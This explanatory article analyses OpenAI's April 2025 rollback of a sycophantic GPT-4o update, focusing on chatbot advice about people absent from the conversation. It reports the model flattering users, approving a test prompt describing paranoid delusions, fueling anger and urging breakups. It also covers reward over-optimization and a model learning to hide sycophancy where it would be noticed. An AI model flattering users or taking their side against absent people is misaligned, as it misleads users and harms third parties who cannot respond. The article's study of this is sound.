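# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and chatbot advice about other people

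## What is sycophancy, and why does it matter when the advice is about someone else?

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that answered most users of its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. OpenAI's account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists among the effects "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". People are usually angry at somebody, often a partner, a parent or a colleague. That person has no part in the user's conversation with the chatbot, but the advice may change how the user treats them.

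ChatGPT is a website and app where a large language model replies to messages that people type. OpenAI added GPT-4o to it in May 2024, and the model became the default "for most users" (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). OpenAI's first post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI released several versions of the model under the name GPT-4o, including five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the first year, so the character of the replies could change without the user choosing anything. OpenAI sometimes described these changes loosely. Its *Model Release Notes* introduced the August 2024 version as one that users "tend to prefer", and added that the company was still researching how to measure and explain differences in behaviour. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August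 2025, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### How a company trains and tests a chat model

A language model first learns to continue text by training on large amounts of it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at this early stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and an international convention on plant varieties. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through post-training, the later training that shapes how it behaves in conversation.

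OpenAI described its post-training for ChatGPT in two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats over many prompts.

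The score a reply receives in this second step is a reward signal. OpenAI combines several of these signals, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's rules, and whether users like it. The April update added one that drew on users' clicks. The relative weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves. This kind of reinforcement learning favors high-scoring replies regardless of why they score well, so if replies that take the user's side get high scores, the model will take the user's side more often.

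People cannot score every reply by hand, so developers commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict human judgment. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the model learns from these choices to score new replies. In the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, if replies A and B have scores a and b, the probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means that A should win about 73% of the time. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) was an early investigation of whether such human judgments contribute to sycophancy.

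Thumbs feedback is cruder because a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply without comparing it to another. OpenAI considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Before a release, developers run offline evaluations, which test the model on a fixed set of prompts without live users. OpenAI's evaluations covered areas including mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Later, in an A/B test, a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. The company compares the two groups on thumbs feedback, choices between replies shown side by side, and how much they use the product.

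### Flattery, false agreement and taking sides

In an invented case, a woman tells ChatGPT that her sister missed her fortieth birthday party and sent only a short apology the next day. She is hurt and asks whether she should cut her sister off.

A reply that opens by telling her how generous and perceptive she is would be flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats praise and agreement as separate behaviours. It defines sycophantic praise as exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not what the user has said is correct. A model could flatter the woman this way and still give her sensible advice about her sister.

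Sycophantic agreement is easier to identify on questions of fact, because there is a right answer. In the paper's terms, agreement is sycophantic when the user's claim is false and genuine when it is true. A model that agrees with a user that 18 − 12 = 5 is therefore being sycophantic. The woman might also make a false factual claim, such as that most psychologists recommend ending contact with a relative who skips a family celebration. A model can correct that claim without knowing anything about her family.

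Her actual question has no such answer to check against. If the model tells her that her sister has shown how little she cares, and that she is right to walk away, it endorses both a course of action and one person's reading of a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy, meaning affirmation of the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. It can occur even when the model contradicts what the user literally said. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". A test that checked only for agreement with the user's stated claim would not flag that reply as sycophantic.

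The two kinds also call for different tests. According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), studies of what it calls substantive sycophancy typically vary a signal from the user, such as a stated opinion, and check whether the model's judgment changes with it. Social sycophancy can occur without any such change. A model might give the same warm verdict on the sister however the woman phrased her question, and an evaluator would then need an independent idea of what a reasonable reply looks like.

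*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, since agreement is often the correct response. It puts moral and interpersonal questions in their own category, with two typical failures. In one, the model approves a moral stance to please the user without engaging with its difficulty. In the other, the model builds on a loaded description of someone, collaborating with "one-sided narratives about absent third parties".

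Under their scheme, a statement such as "My boss yelled at me today" counts as unverifiable, but graders assume it arises from real events unless the claim itself has features of distorted thinking. On that approach, the model should accept that the sister missed the party and that the woman is hurt. The message doesn't establish why the sister stayed away, so a reply that supplies a motive goes beyond it. A worked example from Bhattacharjee and colleagues makes a similar distinction. A tenant's landlord ignored black mould for six months, the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems, and the tenant now plans to wreck the landlord's ratings by posting reviews from several accounts. The better of two sample replies accepts the grievance and supports an honest, documented review, but objects to the fake ones. The sycophantic reply moves from justified sympathy to approving the plan.

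A model can endorse a user's view without saying so. If the woman asks only for help wording a final message to her sister, a model that drafts it without comment has accepted her premise. Cheng and colleagues compared replies that affirmed the user with replies that disapproved, and had no neutral condition, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. A model can also fail the user by inventing excuses for the sister or treating a well-founded complaint as one view among several. If the woman had described years of threats and theft, supporting her decision to cut contact might be the right answer. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and colleagues label the harm of wrongly agreeing and the harm of wrongly pushing back separately. However, they assess both for the particular user in the conversation and have no separate label for harm to the person under discussion.

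OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy two weeks before it released the April update. The 11 April version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, contained a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". The assistant was meant to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". On objective questions, the facts in its answers were not to change with the user's phrasing. On subjective questions, it could explain its view and assumptions. When users wanted criticism of their ideas or work, it was to act as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise".

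The examples under that rule were a definition of the electoral college, a haiku about a late meal from McDonald's, and a question about which president the assistant preferred, none of which involved a quarrel. In the closest example, from the passage just above that forbids white lies, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive it. OpenAI marked "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a violation and approved a reply that the assistant cannot predict how she will respond. The same restraint would fit the birthday party, since the model has no more evidence of what the sister thinks than of what the girlfriend thinks. But a developer who wanted to test for it would have had to extend the written rule to a situation that its examples did not cover.

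### The person who is not in the conversation

Requests like the woman's were becoming common. OpenAI said it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had even a year before, and acknowledged that this use had not been a primary focus. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

The most detailed figures come from a later study by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of one million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. About 6% were requests for guidance on what the user should do, and 12% of those requests concerned relationships. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. A common pattern was Claude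 agreeing outright that the other party was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. Users argued back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, and across all subjects sycophancy was twice as frequent when they did so (18% compared with 9%). These figures describe Claude's users in 2026, and a model did the grading, so they cannot establish how often GPT-4o behaved this way a year earlier. They do suggest that sycophancy can be much more frequent in advice about other people than the average for all advice indicates.

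One reason is that the model has little evidence. It has the woman's account of the party and can't ask her sister whether she was ill, whether she received the invitation, or what had happened between them the month before. A friend of the family might know. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), an interview study of young adults in the United States, one participant worried that "AI can have bias in your favor", and the study notes that a chatbot that hears only one person's version of a conflict can reinforce it. Of the young adults *ASIDE* (2026) surveyed about using AI after a conflict with a partner, 55.9% had used it to infer what the other person was doing or thinking. One participant said her partner's AI "kept exaggerating and deepening the conflict" after hearing only his side. That is one person's recollection of someone else's chats, but she knew about them,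 and others discussed in this way may not.

In the invented case, the woman reads the reply, feels understood and clicks thumbs-up. If she is in an A/B test, OpenAI can also measure how much she keeps using ChatGPT. Her sister may lose a relationship over the advice, but she doesn't rate the reply and may never find out about it. Even if she uses ChatGPT and rates its replies to her, those ratings have no connection to the reply about her. Economists call a harm like this, which falls on someone outside the exchange, an externality.

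Asking for a rating later would solve only part of the problem. If the woman regretted the break with her sister after a year, a measure of her long-term satisfaction could in principle detect that. It would still miss what her sister had lost, and if the woman never regretted the break, the advice would count as a success.

The woman's ratings won't necessarily go against her sister's interests. Many people who complain about a relative want to keep the relationship, so she might give a thumbs-down to a reply that told her to end it. Training could also use a grader in addition to user ratings, and a grader applying the *Model Spec* could give a low score to a reply that confidently judges the sister from a single message. How much this protected the sister would depend on how heavily training weighted that score relative to the woman's approval.

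## What happened between 24 April and 2 May 2025?

Well before the April update, some people disliked how ChatGPT talked to them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that at the start of the year, Reddit users complained of a "praise bias" and said they could not get critical feedback from the app. OpenAI released a revision of GPT-4o on 27 March. CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* reports that around then another user wrote that the model had gone from neutral and informative to talking "like a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids". The March revision is probably the version that users got back a month later, so these early complaints matter for judging what the rollback achieved.

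### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the next update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. A small number of people had already used it in an A/B test. Staff called this version HH, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

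The public heard little about what had changed. On the Friday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X: "we updated GPT-4o today! improved both intelligence and personality." BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) complained that he had not explained how or why. In its release notes, OpenAI listed better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", meant to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes". OpenAI did not mention in the notes that it had given users' ratings a new role in training. It later counted this among its mistakes, explaining that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

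Altman acknowledged the problem the same Friday. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) quotes his post, in which he wrote "yeah it glazes too much" and promised a fix. ("Glazes" is slang for "praises excessively.") OpenAI left the update running over the weekend while it monitored usage and feedback.

By then people were posting many screenshots of their chats on X and Reddit. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reports that when one user told the model they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", it answered "That's incredibly powerful". On Sunday 27 April OpenAI concluded that the model's behaviour "wasn't meeting our expectations". Late that day Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", although he thought parts of it were very good.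 He promised some fixes that day and others during the week.

The first fix, late on Sunday night, was a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. A company can rewrite these in minutes without retraining the model. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on Monday that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". OpenAI did not publish either version. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces both, which a user known for extracting such text had obtained from ChatGPT. The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one instructed it to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

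The instruction to match the user's vibe was probably not to blame, although it may well lead a model to answer a user's anger at her husband in an equally angry tone. Willison added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed this, that other observers had seen the line in the prompt for a lot longer, and that the new wording was a stopgap until the company could restore the old model. As Lambert (2025) pointed out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, OpenAI had changed the model itself as well as the prompt, so new instructions could only work against tendencies already created by training. Even McLaughlin claimed only that the model should now be "slightly better".

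OpenAI started the full rollback on Monday 28 April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams behind ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled thinking "We need to solve it frickin' quickly". The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday 29 April Altman wrote that it was complete for free users and that paying users should follow later that day.

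Lambert estimated that the episode lasted about three and a half days, but a paying user who received the update early on Thursday 24 April could have had it for more than five. OpenAI published its first explanation late on Tuesday 29 April and a much longer one on Friday 2 May.

### The exchanges users published

Most of the screenshots showed the model praising users' own ideas and talents, and far fewer concerned anyone else. In a much-shared example from Reddit, it called a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" genius. Willison noted that the user had also published the prompt that produced the reply. People post the replies that amuse or alarm them most, so the screenshots cannot show how often ordinary users met the same behaviour.

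In the best known of those few, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and had left their family, "because I know they made the radio signals come through the walls". ChatGPT congratulated the user on "standing up for yourself and taking control of your own life" and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) traced the exchange to @AISafetyMemes, an X account that often criticises AI.

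This was a test. VentureBeat called the message an "example prompt", and two days later, in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), described a user "pretending to espouse paranoid delusions". Other accounts leave this out. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists the exchange as a reported case in which a user "claimed" these things. A press report that the blog Awesome Capital reposted words the message slightly differently and treats it as sincere. Somebody may have run a similar prompt again, or only copied the first one loosely. The same report describes a user who "claimed to kill cats and cows over a toaster". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies this as a make-believe version of the trolley problem.

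A test can still show how a model responds to a given message, and this message contained clear signs of a psychotic episode. The reply, as VentureBeat printed it, never mentions the family. It says the writer is listening to "what you know deep down", which doesn't challenge the accusation against the relatives and comes close to endorsing it. But the writer of the message had already left home, so the model was approving a decision already made, and no real family was involved. It is also unclear which system prompt the model was using. VentureBeat dated the X post to Monday, after OpenAI's Sunday-night change, but the account could have run the prompt earlier.

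A similar story from those days is easily confused with this one. In the BBC report *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken describes a Reddit user who said the chatbot had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication with the words "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". The user presented the exchange as their own experience and, in Gerken's account, did not mention leaving a family. OpenAI declined to comment on the case.

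The only complaint about a specific couple came from the Reddit user DepthHour1669, whose post VentureBeat quoted at length. A friend with relationship problems had been asking ChatGPT for help. The model had once been "actually pretty good at that", the user wrote, but now it told the friend that any negative thoughts they had were correct and that "they should break up". Clement Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, reposted a screenshot of the complaint.

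Unlike the message about radio signals, the friend's request was apparently sincere. The post also describes a change from ChatGPT's earlier behaviour, which makes it more relevant to the update than a single bad reply would be. It is still weak evidence, because the account is second-hand and came without a transcript, in a post accusing OpenAI of psychologically manipulating its users. Nobody outside that conversation knows what the friend told ChatGPT about the relationship. If the friend had described a violent partner, advice to leave may have been sound.

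Two other examples are even less well documented. Gerken mentions a screenshot in which the chatbot seemed to praise a user for being angry at someone who had asked them for directions. This matches what OpenAI later called "fueling anger", and the target was a stranger with no chance to reply, but Gerken does not establish whether the user was serious. That week's issue of the newsletter Transformer, titled *The dangers of sycophancy*, listed "encouraging someone to emotionally abuse their partner" among the examples in circulation. It did not reproduce the exchange, so readers cannot tell what the user asked for or how far the model went.

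These posts make it believable that the April update would side with an angry or suspicious user against someone else, but they don't document any relationship that ended because of it. Reports about couples and families from other months, some much more detailed, have to be judged separately because the people involved may have been using a different version of the model.

### Which version did users get back?

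OpenAI told users that they now had "an earlier version", and in its second post called it "the previous GPT-4o version". It did not give the version's name or date. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. They say that GG was one of the versions Altman had called "sycophant-y", and that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

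*The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives a conflicting account. It names the restored model as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024, but cites no source.

OpenAI's release notes support the New York Times's account. The entry for 29 April reads "We've reverted the most recent update to GPT-4o", and the GPT-4o update listed just before the April one is dated 27 March. To return to the November version, OpenAI would also have had to undo the March update and another from 29 January. The March entry lists cleaner code and better technical problem-solving as improvements, which fits the reason that Hill and Valentino-DeVries give for keeping that version. The November date may have come from the dated model names that OpenAI gives developers. When OpenAI released the March version, it had not yet issued a dated model with those improvements, so a writer looking through the names for the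 "previous" GPT-4o could easily have picked an older one.

GG is therefore the much more likely answer, which limits what the rollback can have achieved. Altman had complained on 27 April about "the last couple" of updates, which, read plainly, means HH and the one before it. eWeek wrote that the problem seemed to stem from the March update. This probably overstates that update's role, because complaints multiplied after 25 April and OpenAI evidently thought the two versions different enough to justify a rollback. But OpenAI said the April update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", which compares it with the previous version. Going back one version removed that increase but left whatever sycophancy GPT-4o had in late March.

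It is hard to say how much that was, because OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced" behaviour but published no measurements of either version in its two posts. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a partner in the first days of May was probably talking to a model whose personality Altman had criticised less than a week earlier.

### OpenAI's two explanations

In a brief post on 29 April, OpenAI admitted that the update had been "overly flattering or agreeable". It said this happened because it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. As a result, it said, the model gave replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company wrote that sycophantic interactions could be "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress".

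In much of the post, OpenAI treated the problem as a matter of taste. It argued that a single default personality could not suit every user, so it would let people choose among several and give feedback during a conversation. It also promised to change its training, widen its testing and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Willison called the post "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published anything about the problem.

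On 2 May OpenAI published a dated sequence of events, an outline of how it trains and tests its models, and an account of the decision to launch. It disclosed the new reward signal based on users' clicks and admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. Three days earlier, OpenAI had described the problem only as insincere compliments. It now said the model had also aimed to please by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

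OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent such a damaging description of its own product, so the sentence is good evidence that the behaviour occurred. It does not show how common the behaviour was. OpenAI did not quote any replies, say how many conversations were involved or explain how it reached this conclusion. It may have examined users' chats, or relied on internal tests and publicly shared screenshots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in this period the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

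Neither post mentions breakups, partners or estrangement. "Fueling anger" would describe a reply that turned a user against a husband or a sister, but also one that made a user angrier at an employer, a politician or a stranger. The safety concerns that OpenAI listed on 2 May were "mental health, emotional over-reliance, or risky behavior", all of which it could assess by looking at the user alone. Its closing remarks on "deeply personal advice" come closest to discussing advice about other people, but they too are about the company's responsibility to the people who depend on ChatGPT for guidance.

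OpenAI also did not say whether it would contact users who had received such advice from the withdrawn version. In July 2025, Georgetown Law listed, among other open questions, how the company had informed users that the replies they received had raised safety concerns.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had called OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin". In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called the second "far better than nothing". He thought OpenAI had given good information about its decision to launch, but much less about how the model became sycophantic.

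## What in the training made the model validate and inflame?

On 2 May, four days after starting the rollback, OpenAI published an "early assessment" that several changes, in combination, "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy". Each major update to GPT-4o involves new post-training, and the company often tests many small adjustments to that process separately before putting them together in one model. The April update included changes to "better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others", and OpenAI wrote that each had looked beneficial individually.

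OpenAI described only one of the changes in any detail, a new reward signal based on users' ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, but it did not say that they would have caused the problem alone.

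Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and found one cause, that in training "they had weighted too heavily the ChatGPT exchanges that users liked". They don't attribute this finding to a named employee or a document.

The two accounts may describe the same mistake. If the weights of the reward signals add up to a fixed total, putting more weight on what users like leaves less for everything else. The accounts differ on whether that change alone was enough to cause the new sycophancy. If the Times is right, OpenAI could have removed most of it by turning down the weight on users' approval, whereas under OpenAI's early assessment, much of it might have remained.

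It is also unclear how new the use of clicks was. On 29 April, OpenAI described "thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback" as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. Three days later it wrote that the April update had "introduced" a signal based on them. Willison was surprised that this was apparently the first such use, since the company had been collecting clicks for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, also took it to be the first, and thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. Both of OpenAI's statements could be true if the company had earlier used clicks indirectly, for instance to choose which conversations to study, and first turned them into a score for the April update. If clicks already influenced the March version, the April update strengthened that influence.

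### How small changes could tip the balance

The quarrel over the missed birthday party can show how a change in weights might work. Suppose ChatGPT could give the woman either of two replies when she asks whether to cut her sister off. A one-sided reply tells her that her sister has shown how little she cares, and that the woman is right to walk away. A balanced reply acknowledges that she is hurt, points out that she doesn't yet know why her sister stayed away, and suggests asking. The scores below are invented for illustration.

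Let the primary reward signal give the one-sided reply 0.4 and the balanced reply 0.7. The user-feedback signal gives the one-sided reply 0.9 and the balanced reply 0.6. If w is the weight on feedback, each reply's total is

reward = (1 − w) × primary + w × feedback

With no weight on feedback (w = 0), the balanced reply leads by 0.3. At w = 0.2 it still leads, 0.68 to 0.50. Both replies score 0.65 at w = 0.5, and the one-sided reply leads 0.70 to 0.64 at w = 0.6. The one-sided reply can win even if the balanced reply's feedback score isn't low, as long as its own feedback score is higher and feedback has enough weight.

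OpenAI's account involves several changes, and they need not all act through w. Suppose the changes to feedback, memory and data each move the margin by 0.12 towards the one-sided reply. The balanced reply still leads by 0.18 after any one change and by 0.06 after any two, but with all three the one-sided reply leads by 0.06. A team that tested each change separately would see the balanced reply win every time.

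A chat model does not always give the highest-scoring reply, though. It produces different replies with different probabilities, and developers commonly restrict how far reinforcement learning can move those probabilities from where they began, because a model that chases reward without limit can drift into text that scores well and is of little use. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the standard formula for this kind of training. The training maximises average reward minus a penalty, which is a number β multiplied by a measure of distance from the starting model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The ideal result is a model in which

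probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

A small β means a weak penalty, so differences in reward have more effect. With only two possible replies, the odds of the one-sided reply are its starting odds multiplied by exp(margin / β), where the margin is its reward minus that of the balanced reply. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the example gives these results:

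| Changes included | Margin of the one-sided reply | Share of replies that are one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | about 5% |
| One | −0.18 | about 14% |
| Two | −0.06 | about 35% |
| Three | +0.06 | about 65% |

Each change moves the margin by the same amount, but the share of one-sided replies rises by different amounts. One change alone adds between nine and ten percentage points to that share. Adding up three such results would suggest that about a third of replies would be one-sided, but the three changes together bring the share to nearly two thirds. Changes that look tolerable in separate tests can therefore produce a very different model when combined, even if they don't interact in any complicated way.

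The result also depends on the starting model. If it had given the one-sided reply only one time in ten, the same three changes would have raised the share to about 17%. This suggests that "fresher data" could matter without changing the reward. If newer training text or sample replies made the model more inclined to take a user's side from the start, reinforcement learning would multiply a larger starting share. OpenAI has not said whether this happened, or whether it trains with this exact formula.

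*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version of the argument. It uses the same formula, but its β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a larger value means stronger training. Its first theorem covers any behaviour that can be measured in a reply. In the notation used here, training makes the behaviour more common exactly when replies that show it have a higher average value of exp(reward / β) than replies that don't. When training is light, it is enough to compare average rewards.

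Under heavier training, a few replies with unusually high scores can determine which kind of reply the model favors. Suppose nine in ten one-sided replies score 0.4 and the tenth, written with great warmth, scores 1.0, while every balanced reply scores 0.6. The one-sided replies average 0.46. But if the model starts out equally likely to give either kind, heavy training (β = 0.1) would make about 85% of its replies one-sided, nearly all of them in the warm style. With lighter training (β = 1), balanced replies would keep a slight majority. A developer who compared only the average scores would therefore wrongly expect the heavily trained model to favor balanced replies.

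Shapira and colleagues also find that training changes a model's replies most when the starting model's replies vary. If it gives a certain kind of reply with probability p, the change from training is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never replies that way. Training therefore has little effect on a sum that the model almost always answers the same way. Whether to break with a sister has no settled answer, so a biased reward probably affects this kind of advice more than it affects arithmetic. This is an inference, since their experiments used factual questions.

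### Why a modest weight can have a large effect

The example takes the two replies as given, but in real training the model keeps producing new ones, and some kinds of improvement are easier to find than others. Lambert thinks OpenAI probably trained a separate reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that this model "likely proved too easy to over-optimize against". He argues that when there are several rewards, reinforcement learning will always optimize the simplest one. In a later lecture, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, he calls this his "intuition", and he doesn't demonstrate it.

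OpenAI could have given feedback a weight that looked cautious and still have badly weakened its primary signal, because a signal's influence depends on how much the model can gain from it as well as on its weight. In an invented example, feedback has a weight of 0.2 and the primary signal has a weight of 0.8. If warmer wording can raise the feedback score by 0.5, it adds 0.10 to the total. If better judgement about families can raise the primary score by only 0.05 in the same amount of training, it adds 0.04. Most of the improvement then comes from warmth.

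Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) published the reward weights for a similar system in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained three versions of a chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The versions differed only in the weight given to a model's prediction that the user would react with a heart emoji, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, so the researchers could attribute changes in the results to that weight. In a live trial, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and the weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores in offline tests fell by about 4% and 16%, respectively.

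The increases in hearts were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. This suggests that a reward based on users' reactions can have its greatest effect in conversations where people discuss someone else. But Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot took users' sides against their partners.

ChatGPT's clicks could also be biased because the person who rates the reply is the person who wrote the message. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left the company, wrote in a post that Lambert quotes that sycophancy "probably results when you have the same person doing the prompting and labeling". Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture, which they had not tested. They reason that a rater who shares the user's mistaken belief will prefer replies that agree with it, and nobody is more likely to share it than the user. This reason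 seems even stronger in a quarrel, because the user is also a party to the dispute. A stranger rating the two replies about the sister might well prefer the balanced one.

### From praise to anger

Giving too much weight to users' approval in training easily explains the flattery. It doesn't by itself explain why the model also fueled users' anger, as OpenAI described, and the company hasn't explained this. Most likely, users' clicks rewarded replies that matched their mood. This is an inference from how such a signal works, and OpenAI has disclosed nothing that would confirm it.

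A user who is excited about a business plan or furious with a sister will tend to approve of a reply that shares the feeling. A model trained on such users' clicks can score well in both cases by picking up the feeling and adding to it, without learning separately to praise entrepreneurs and condemn sisters. In a quarrel, the feeling is a grievance against somebody, so the habit that elsewhere produces compliments leads the model to judge a person who isn't there.

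Shapira and colleagues describe the bias in raters' preferences as a preference for whatever stance the user signals, "not a global tilt toward any particular side of a debate". If the sister had written to ChatGPT the same evening about an ungrateful relative who makes a scene over a party, a model with this bias would have supported her too.

OpenAI's list of effects includes "validating doubts" and "reinforcing negative emotions", which also suggests mood-matching. A model that had learned only to make people feel good about themselves would try to talk them out of doubts and low moods. However, in the example from Cheng and colleagues, the model reassures a user who admits a wrong, which goes against the user's mood but protects their self-image. A model could learn both habits, since users may reward both.

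Han and colleagues also rewarded users' reactions in their experiment at Meta, and their model became "more positive and bubbly", with more exclamation marks. It also said goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. They report nothing resembling anger. A thumbs-up is a different signal from a heart, and people may well give one to a reply that backs them in a fight. But the experiment shows that training on users' reactions can make a model cheerful without teaching it to share a bad mood, so OpenAI's training on users' clicks need not have had the effect described here.

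The primary signal may also have been better at catching flattery than at catching replies that took the user's side against someone else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that a developer who tries to train sycophancy away may instead teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". A grader can easily tell that a foolish business idea isn't "genius", but has much less evidence for judging a reply's claim that the sister doesn't care. If the primary signal worked this way, weakening it would have let through some crude flattery, while one-sided advice would already have been getting through.

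### What memory may have added

OpenAI's list of changes includes memory, the information about a user that ChatGPT keeps from one conversation to the next. The company had seen that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but said it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. According to Lambert, memory includes key facts that the model extracts, the user's custom instructions, a search through earlier chats and perhaps recent clicks. Latent Space's *Please stop forcing Clippy on those who want Anton* notes that OpenAI had released an improved version of memory the same month as the rollback.

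Unlike a reward signal, stored information affects a reply as the model writes it. Suppose the woman has complained about her sister in five earlier chats. ChatGPT might now receive a note that her sister is unreliable. That note would look like background knowledge, although it came from the same person as the new complaint, and the model would have even less reason to hold back. Columbia Journalism Review reports on a study of 2,050 memory entries from eighty people who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT, in which the system had created 96% of the entries without being asked.

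Mowshowitz expected memory to make sycophancy more effective, "if only because the AI now knows which answers would express sycophancy". Research on other systems gives him some support. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which context from two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a model made four of five models more agreeable when giving personal advice. A condensed profile of the user had the greatest effect. *Recalling Too Well* tested three systems that add long-term memory to a model and found more user-affirming moral judgements.

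Neither study examined the April update, so OpenAI's caveat still stands for that update. But the caveat is weak, because OpenAI did not say what it had compared. Lambert also points out that features of this kind are extremely hard to test, because a developer would have to invent realistic histories for every sort of user. An average over all users could easily hide an effect concentrated among people who keep returning to the same quarrel.

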